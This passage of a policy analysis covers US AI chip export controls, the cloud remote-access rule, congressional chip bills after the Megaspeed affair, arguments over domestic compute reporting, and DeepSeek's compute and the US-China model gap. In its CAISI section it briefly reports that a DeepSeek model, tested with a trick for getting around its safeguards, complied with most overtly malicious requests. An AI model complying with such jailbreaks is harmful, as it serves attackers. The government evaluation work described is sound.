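Exporters have to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping.

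The National Law Review commentary calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit. The domestic rule, which only required reporting, began at a cluster 133 times as large.

BIS says it aims to deny rivals computing power at a level useful for training or running advanced models. For training, 758 H100s is very little, since at 40 percent of top speed they would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26-operation run. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on running finished models, or as a precaution against a Chinese company renting many small amounts from unconnected suppliers.

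A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, along with the 10^26 threshold.

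BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale doubts that current law gives BIS all the power it claims, partly because the agency had sought a new law for this purpose. BIS also maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

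### The Megaspeed affair and the defence bill

Even before the November rule, hawks in Congress had wanted to limit the administration's discretion. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Unlike the reporting duty, the bill would have benefited AI companies at home. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy.

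The politics changed after 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to the newspaper, American intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November, resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded.

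The Times also reported that Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. The episode gave members of both parties a reason to distrust a system that left chip exports to the administration, even without proof that Nvidia's lawyers had stopped the investigation.

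Their main response was the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks sponsored with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Commerce Department can loosen chip controls without asking Congress, as it did for the H200. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill would give Congress a larger role in reviewing such changes. It would also ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported a few days later that it would last at least 18 months.

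The MATCH Act targets the tools that China needs to make its own chips. American officials would first press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales by the chipmaking equipment companies ASML and Tokyo Electron, then impose controls on foreign companies if necessary. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the later one would let them do so with American permission. A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require sellers to track exported chips.

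By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The Senate version contained all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep them in the final text. His party won both chambers in the November elections, and he was due to become Speaker in January. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions.

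Mast said the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, but Trump had not publicly supported the bills by mid-November. Trump had repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips from China, so he may have hesitated mainly because the bill would limit his own discretion.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final package. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that the bills had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the package. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the chip provisions had a good chance of becoming law.

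### What the controls tell BIS about compute at home

The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States because, according to the National Law Review commentary, a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, which would apply if the same chips were in Malaysia. Under the customer-identification rule proposed in 2024, the government would at least have learned about some of these customers.

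Export controls produce a few figures on American companies as a by-product. To show that its sales to China are within the cap, a chip seller has to know how many H200s it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The monthly reports for the five countries give BIS details of chips going to American-owned data centres there. BIS might have learned more from the diffusion rule, since a cloud company would almost certainly have had to count its chips at home to show that it kept 75 percent of its chips in the United States and allied countries. BIS has since removed that requirement.

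These figures do not show what the chips are used for. A developer that installs its chips in the United States and trains its own model on them needs no export licence. The chip and cloud rules do not require the company to tell BIS about the training run, even if it is the largest in the world.

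## Who holds both views, and their reasons

Donald Trump acted on both views on his first day back in office, when he revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 and asked for tighter export controls. Vice President JD Vance and people at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, have since defended both views in public. There is much less evidence that the members of Congress who led the campaign for chip controls hold both views, and some politicians who talk about China in similar terms wanted domestic requirements that went further than Biden's.

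### What hawks said about the reporting duty

Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said in the same sentence that he would ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Fortune (2024) reported that the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In January 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) gave a more economic reason, that Biden's requirements for AI companies were unnecessarily burdensome and threatened American technological leadership.

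Vance expressed both views in a speech in Paris in February 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". Steptoe also describes Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, and Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, as longtime China hawks. Both served in the administration that ended the duty, but that doesn't show what either man thought of it.

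At Heritage, the two views come from different people. Daniel Cochrane, a technology policy associate there, welcomed the revocation in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). He called Biden's attempt to monitor and control new models a "dangerous framework". Sixteen months later, West (2026) argued for the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* West lobbies the House for Heritage Action, the think tank's political arm.

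David Feith has given the best general statement of the position. He worked on technology and national security in Trump's White House and is now at the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that strict export controls are consistent with light-touch regulation at home. He was speaking about regulation in general, so this is only indirect evidence of his view on reporting.

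Others with defence backgrounds welcomed the revocation without necessarily supporting chip controls. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called it "a great move" in The Washington Times (2025), arguing that AI's problems required faster innovation. Rebecca Grant, a defence analyst, approved of it in the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*. But she also pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed to have managed with less capable chips, which does not suggest support for Biden's export controls.

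Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to more than 50 agencies, so someone who welcomed its end could still want some of the reporting required by section 4.2. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the Washington Examiner that Biden had created a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules, but he considered basic monitoring of the top AI labs essential for national security.

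It is less clear whether John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House select committee on China, hold both views. Ten days after the revocation, they asked Waltz to consider new controls on the chips DeepSeek used and on shipments through risky third countries, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). They cited the export memorandum that Trump had signed on the day he ended the reporting duty, which shows support for the memorandum but not necessarily for everything else he signed that day. The position of Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, is similarly unclear. In *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), his office's announcement of a chip bill, he called denying Beijing AI chips essential to national security, but that remark does not address domestic reporting.

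Mitt Romney's group of senators wanted more domestic oversight than Executive Order 14110 imposed, which included no licence requirement. In April 2024, Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in a letter describing the new reporting duty. They asked Congress to consider a permanent framework for extreme risks, according to Senator Reed's office (2024). Their own version, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, would have required developers to notify a federal body before training a frontier model and to get a licence before releasing it.

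The group introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act that December, with the Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department to work with industry on defending models against misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. Lawmakers who want to stay ahead of foreign rivals can evidently also support oversight of AI developers.

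Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a clearer case of a China hawk who wants rules at home. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) would cut AI ties with China, and its definition of technology ranges from graphics chips to cloud services. In December 2025, when Trump was preparing to block state AI laws, Hawley opposed a moratorium but said "We should be doing something, though", according to Semafor's *AI regulation delays plague Congress*. He was calling for federal rules of some kind, not specifically for compute reporting.

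Some of Trump's populist supporters distrust the chip sellers and the AI developers equally. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that Joe Allen, who covers AI on Steve Bannon's podcast, warned Republicans not to hand the future to "the Jensen Huangs and the Elon Musks and the Sam Altmans", the chief executives of Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI.

### Why treat foreign and domestic controls differently?

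Hawks tend to judge AI policy by its effect on the American lead over China. Feith told the senators that compute would probably decide the contest. He cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce 160,000 at most. Someone who thinks compute is decisive has a strong reason to support controls that preserve this gap, but reporting on American training runs would not obviously widen it.

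But with more than forty times Huawei's output, the United States can probably handle some paperwork. A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from an American model. Feith described Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyberattacks, and he expected similar moments in biology. He saw this as a reason to keep the technology from China. It is an equally good reason for the government to want to know when a company in California is about to train something more capable.

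A second argument is that domestic requirements slow American developers but not their Chinese rivals. In March 2024, Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm wrote that Biden's "aggressive regulation" could make America lose its leadership in AI, according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. At the House Oversight Committee hearing that month, Adam Thierer cited Europe as a warning, saying that 18 of the 25 largest digital technology companies were American and that it was hard to name any based in Europe.

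Even if regulation explains that difference, Thierer was comparing 25 years of policy for the whole internet, which is a very different burden from a quarterly report from at most 15 companies. Export controls slow American companies too. Turkel warns in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, a Hudson Institute report that supports tough enforcement against China, that lost foreign sales can leave chip companies with less money for research. Anyone who backs those controls has already accepted that burdening American firms is sometimes worth it.

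Many conservatives also expected federal agencies to abuse what they learned. Cochrane argued that officials had closed-door access to the most powerful models and could press developers to make "fixes" before release. He saw this as an attempt to build censorship into AI, citing Google's Gemini, which had produced images of black Nazis. The example shows that a company can make a bad product while trying to please the government, but not that reporting to BIS contributed. BIS could not have ordered changes, but informal pressure is a realistic worry because BIS also decides on export licences that some of the same companies need.

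The fear that reporting would lead to something stricter also had some basis. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, Cruz complained that colleagues were using "doomsday" scenarios to justify licensing regimes and a new agency to police computer code. The Romney group's framework did begin with notices and end with licences, though Congress would probably have had to agree to a move from reporting to licensing.

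Democrats have the same worry when a Republican is president. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, warned that the administration could pressure AI firms to change their products to suit the president's partisan aims (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

But if the risk of political abuse ruled out a government power, it would also rule out export licensing. The administration has traded permission to sell chips for a share of the revenue, and the Megaspeed affair raised suspicions that Nvidia's lawyers had got a smuggling investigation moved. Hawks responded by proposing the AI Overwatch Act rather than asking Congress to abolish export licences. Feith says the act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive chip sales. Congress could supervise a reporting duty in much the same way.

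Critics of the duty also accept national-security powers over foreign trade but not over research at home. Export controls have the stronger precedent. West traces them to the Export Control Act of 1949, and Feith remarks that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. On domestic rules, Chilson (2024), a witness at the March 2024 hearing, accepted many of the order's instructions to agencies but called section 4.2 a misuse of the Defense Production Act because it imposed new obligations on private companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in January 2025 that the required disclosures had no real link to the act's production goals.

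In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, that the Defense Production Act was for securing munitions in wartime and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that modern defence depends on AI, data centres and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which reports the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), sides with Obernolte and says the authority can only come from Congress.

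That objection is to how Biden created the duty, and Congress could resolve it by passing a law. Mike Rounds, who had denied in 2024 that AI was a national emergency, told Semafor in December 2025 that AI rules were something "we should do at the congressional level" rather than leave to the states. Export controls are also hard to separate from domestic oversight. Feith counts Chinese companies' access to rented chips inside the United States as a gap in export controls, and closing it would require American data centres to identify their customers and probably to tell the government who they are.

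Some supporters of both views may think that companies will cooperate without being legally required to. In April 2026 the White House promised to work with American developers against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Moolenaar approved, saying in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026) that government and the private sector "must work together". His statement shows the kind of cooperation that hawks like, though he was not proposing it as a replacement for the reporting duty.

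Cooperation is easy here because the companies are the victims and want the government's help. A developer has much less reason to volunteer a test result that might delay its next product. Hawks recognize that chip sellers also have little reason to cooperate. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar wants export controls that are "strictly enforced", and nobody in his camp proposes to rely on Nvidia's goodwill. Some people who fear federal influence are wary of voluntary schemes too. When Trump issued an order on AI security in June 2026 that avoided mandatory licensing, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* warned that "cooperation" could become industrial policy by another name.

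### A toy model of the American lead

A simple model with invented numbers combines the first two reasons. If a measure delays China's AI development by C months and America's by A months, the American lead changes by C - A months. A hawk who cares only about the lead supports the measure if C is greater than A.

| Measure | Delay to China (C) | Delay to America (A) | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
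| **Chip ban** | 6 months | 0.5 months | +5.5 months |
| **Reporting duty** | 0 months | 0.1 months | -0.1 months |

Hawks can back the chip ban and oppose the reporting duty without contradiction because they judge both by whether the policy costs China more than it costs the United States. The reporting duty fails this test. The ban passes because it costs China far more than it costs American firms, even though it costs those firms five times as much as the duty.

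In the model, the reporting duty alone also matters little to someone who thinks this way. If the United States starts with a lead of 12 months, the chip ban extends it to 17.5 months, and adding the duty brings it down to 17.4, a difference of three days. The model can explain strong opposition to the duty only if it includes the fear that reporting will lead to something worse. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the duty turns into a licensing system that delays American developers by another three months. The duty then shortens the expected lead by 0.1 + 0.1 x 3 = 0.4 months, four times as much as before.

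If accidents and loss of control at home also matter, the rule needs another term, S, for the safety a measure provides, measured in the months of lead people would give up for it. A measure passes if C + S is greater than A. If a catastrophe caused by an American model would be as bad as losing 120 months of lead, and the reporting duty lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, S is 0.001 x 120 = 0.12 months. The duty then barely passes. With the risk of licensing included, it would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe by a third of a percentage point to pass.

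The argument is then about whether reports prevent accidents, which the model can't settle. A report prevents an accident only if someone reads it and acts on it, so a hawk could care a great deal about accidents and still set S to zero for this duty. The zero in the China column is also open to challenge, since the duty might make it harder for China to steal American models.

Counting accidents can also change the result for the chip ban. A longer lead might give American developers time to be careful, which would strengthen the case for the ban. But if the ban made both countries rush, S would be negative. With the same invented numbers, the ban would fail if it raised the chance of a catastrophe by more than about 4.6 percentage points.

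### The case against both kinds of control

Someone could accept the hawk's rule and reject both measures. A chip ban would fail the rule, as the reporting duty does, if it delayed China by two months and America by three because China built its own chips sooner and American companies lost the sales that pay for research. *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, openly takes this position. It welcomes Trump's reversal of Biden's precautionary approach at home and criticises him for letting Biden's export controls take effect.

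David Sacks and Nvidia are the best-known names associated with this pair of views, but neither fits it perfectly. Sacks attacked the diffusion rule but wanted aggressive steps against chip smuggling. In December 2025, Trump ordered him and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to recommend a national framework that would displace many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). So Sacks opposes broad controls on both exports and domestic AI, but not every control. Nvidia's vice president of external affairs wrote that Biden's chip limits would only weaken American competitiveness, according to Semafor, but that does not show what the company thought of reporting training runs.

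Cruz came close to opposing both export controls and domestic oversight in January 2025, when he and Maria Cantwell objected to "draconian restrictions" on chip exports. But he was objecting to a worldwide framework, and his tone on domestic rules has since changed. In June 2026 he said Congress must address catastrophic risk without ceding ground to China, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*.

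The main argument against export limits is that China's dependence on American chips gives the United States an advantage. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, defended sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 by saying the United States wanted the Chinese to keep using American technology. Axios reported that he told CNBC China would get only the "fourth best" chips. The administration abandoned that limit five months later, when it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) adds that the act's priority rule for American buyers would have accelerated China's AI ambitions and kept chipmakers from getting fair market prices.

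Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied to Lutnick's argument by saying that H20 sales would solve "China's biggest bottleneck". His group had also warned in late 2024 against scrapping Biden's order, so it supports both chip export controls and domestic compute oversight.

Feith doubts that selling chips to China would persuade it to stop making its own, because it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls. These examples show that China pursues self-reliance even without such controls, but not whether controls affect how quickly it becomes self-reliant. Feith also thinks that Chinese firms with American chips could train better models and sell Chinese AI systems to other countries, which would cost American companies more than they earned from the chips.

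By April 2026, China had received none of the H200s that the United States had agreed in December 2025 to sell it, and Feith thought that resistance from the Chinese government might be part of the reason. If so, that weakens Lutnick's case, because a country that turns down good American chips is hard to keep dependent on them. But critics of export controls can answer that China might have been less determined to do without American chips if the United States had not restricted them for three years.

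## What each side concluded from DeepSeek

In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. People who wanted tighter export controls, looser export controls or fewer rules at home all cited the models as evidence for their position.

### What DeepSeek built, and for how much

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so trains it to reason at length before it replies. R1 performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week after R1's release, a sell-off wiped more than $1 trillion off American stocks, according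 to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025).

Most of the useful numbers are about V3. It has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training text at 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, the compute was:

6 x (3.7 x 10^10) x (1.48 x 10^13) ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

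That is 30 times below the American reporting threshold of 10^26, and a third of the European one.

The hardware figures fit this estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is an H100 with slower connections, which Nvidia made for China under the 2022 rules. At an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers, those hours would supply about 9.5 x 10^24 operations, so DeepSeek would have needed 35 percent of top speed, which is normal for a large run. Both sets of figures come from DeepSeek, and outsiders can check only the size of the model, not the number of tokens. But DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with this model, and misreporting on that scale is hard to believe.

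The cost figure is much easier to misread. Later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek states in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure is also for V3, although Meyer and others attached it to R1.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites a SemiAnalysis report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. He puts their price at about $1 billion. A company uses such chips for years and for many models, so their price is closer to what it costs to be able to attempt a training run than to the rent for a single successful one.

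### Did the export controls fail?

Two days after the sell-off, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because they pushed Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's technical report gives this some support. The company put a lot of work into having its chips exchange data while computing, which matters most when the connections between chips are slow.

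With better chips, DeepSeek might have built a model at least as good. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers with far more chips could use them too.

V3 was also a poor test of the controls in force when it came out. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China for about a year, until BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. The technology policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress that, according to former officials, the government understood the problem by December 2022. Nvidia's sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, though Allen had no figure for H800s alone. DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, according to RAND. This is good evidence that BIS wrote the 2022 rule badly and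 took too long to fix it, but it shows little about the 2023 rule.

Supporters of the controls asked for more time. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Meyer that the controls had cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent so far and might need another year or two to have a strong effect. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* also argued for patience, and recommended better technology for BIS and a whistleblower programme to catch smugglers. The claim that a policy needs more time is hard to disprove if the deadline keeps moving, but Bresnick gave a timeframe, under which the effect should be visible by early 2027.

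### Amodei's case that DeepSeek was on trend

Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks before R1 came out. His essay is nonetheless the most careful argument that DeepSeek did not discredit the controls.

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the previous year's leading American models, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. Together, these two factors would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than those models without any special breakthrough. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

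The factor of four is Amodei's own guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was a factor of 1.68 a year, for improvements in algorithms alone. At that rate, a company on trend would have paid about $13 million, and DeepSeek's cost would be less than half of that. Amodei thinks the 2020 estimate is out of date and leaves out better hardware, which is reasonable, but whether DeepSeek was on trend depends heavily on which estimate a reader accepts.

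His argument about the purpose of the controls doesn't depend on the trend. He expected the most powerful AI systems to require millions of chips, and he wrote that the controls were not designed to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands. On this view, DeepSeek proved that Chinese engineers were good, which made limiting their hardware more important.

### What investigators said about smuggling

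Nvidia has never been able to legally sell the H100 in China, so any H100s in DeepSeek's fleet must have been smuggled. The H800s probably arrived before the October 2023 ban, and the H20 was still legal when Amodei wrote. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls.

In April 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In the summary, the committee wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on Nvidia chips and that the company "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted". Chips that were restricted by then could have been legal when DeepSeek bought them. That was true of the H800 and of the H20, which the administration had blocked that same month.

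Nine days later the House Select Committee on the CCP's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated without any such caution that DeepSeek had obtained illicitly diverted chips through shell companies and other intermediaries. The investigation recommended wider export controls and better enforcement. The history of the H800 would have supported much of that recommendation even if DeepSeek had bought no smuggled chips.

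Feith cites a later Epoch AI analysis, which estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. The analysis can't show what DeepSeek had in 2024, but it is evidence against Amodei's earlier view that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

### Learning from American models

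DeepSeek may also have relied on compute that it did not report. The House committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation, training its model on answers from American models. DeepSeek's technical report describes distilling its own R1 series into V3, which is ordinary practice. Amodei took no position on the committee's accusation.

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress came from distillation.

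If DeepSeek did learn from American models, 3.3 x 10^24 operations is still a fair count for its own training run, but it would understate the computing needed to reach that level without another model to learn from. V3 would then be weaker evidence that advanced AI has become cheap. Chip controls would not stop a company from copying a model's answers. Preventing that requires limits on who can use American models, or better detection by the companies that run them.

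### What DeepSeek implied for rules at home

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Sacks added that China obviously would not. Meyer points out that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its AI companies.

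DeepSeek's numbers do little to support Sacks's argument against the reporting duty. An American company that trained V3 would not have had to report the run, which used a thirtieth of the threshold amount of compute, or the 2,048 chips, which were about a fiftieth of a reportable cluster. Even a single cluster of all 50,000 Hopper chips would have fallen below the threshold, counting 16-bit operations. His argument is stronger against other parts of the order, or against stricter rules that might have followed.

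Trump was calmer. He called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, but when a reporter asked whether it was a national security threat, he said no and called cheaper AI "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025). Bresnick expected national security officials to be less pleased. Two weeks later, Vance's speech in Paris combined both halves of the hawkish position.

Sacks repeated his argument in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in some coding tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. The approval scheme was still a proposal, so it can't have slowed the American models that Kimi K3 was competing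 with. The argument is more reasonable as a warning about the future, since a company that has to wait for approval loses time.

Critics of compute thresholds, such as the Center for Data Innovation, could also cite DeepSeek's V3 as an efficient model that stays under the threshold. But according to BIS, virtually every model in use in 2024 was under it, so V3's American rivals almost certainly were too. V3 did show how quickly a developer could approach the previous year's best models with less compute, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. DeepSeek is also based in Hangzhou, so no American threshold would have required it to report to BIS.

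### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2025 Sacks estimated the American lead at three to six months (Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). Amodei thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. The government began publishing its own measurements that September through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models for security risks.

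CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model did similar work for 35 percent less. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates".

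DeepSeek previewed its next major model, V4, in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) found that the V4 Pro version was about eight months behind the American frontier. To calculate this, it borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

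CAISI then converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen, and CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

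As an agency under Lutnick, CAISI has some incentive to find that American models are ahead. But it also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its 2025 finding on cost. CAISI has been less open on other subjects. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained in August that it had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers.

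CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for a model from another Beijing company, especially in cybersecurity. The table shows GLM-5.2's lags, calculated from release dates.

| Chinese model | Estimate by | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3**, December 2024 | Amodei | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation | 7 to 10 months |
| **DeepSeek R1**, January 2025 | Sacks, on Fox News | o1 | 3 to 6 months |
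| **DeepSeek V4 Pro**, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| **GLM-5.2**, June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| **GLM-5.2**, cybersecurity only | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

These estimates don't show a steady trend. Estimates made just after a strong Chinese release can make the gap look smaller than usual. Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures the gap in performance instead of months, put it at a record low of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times.

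A highly ranked model can also be unreliable. When British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network, it finished one attempt in ten, while the best publicly released American models finished six or seven (NIST (2026)). That success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try again.

By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put it at up to nine months, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September, and attributed the change mainly to tighter limits on renting chips and better defences against distillation. But BIS's remote-access rule had been in force for barely a week, and existing data centres had 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can hardly explain the quality of models already released. A reported delay to the next GLM models, which Reuters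 linked to reduced access to chips, is a more plausible early effect.

### Why both halves of the hawkish position gained

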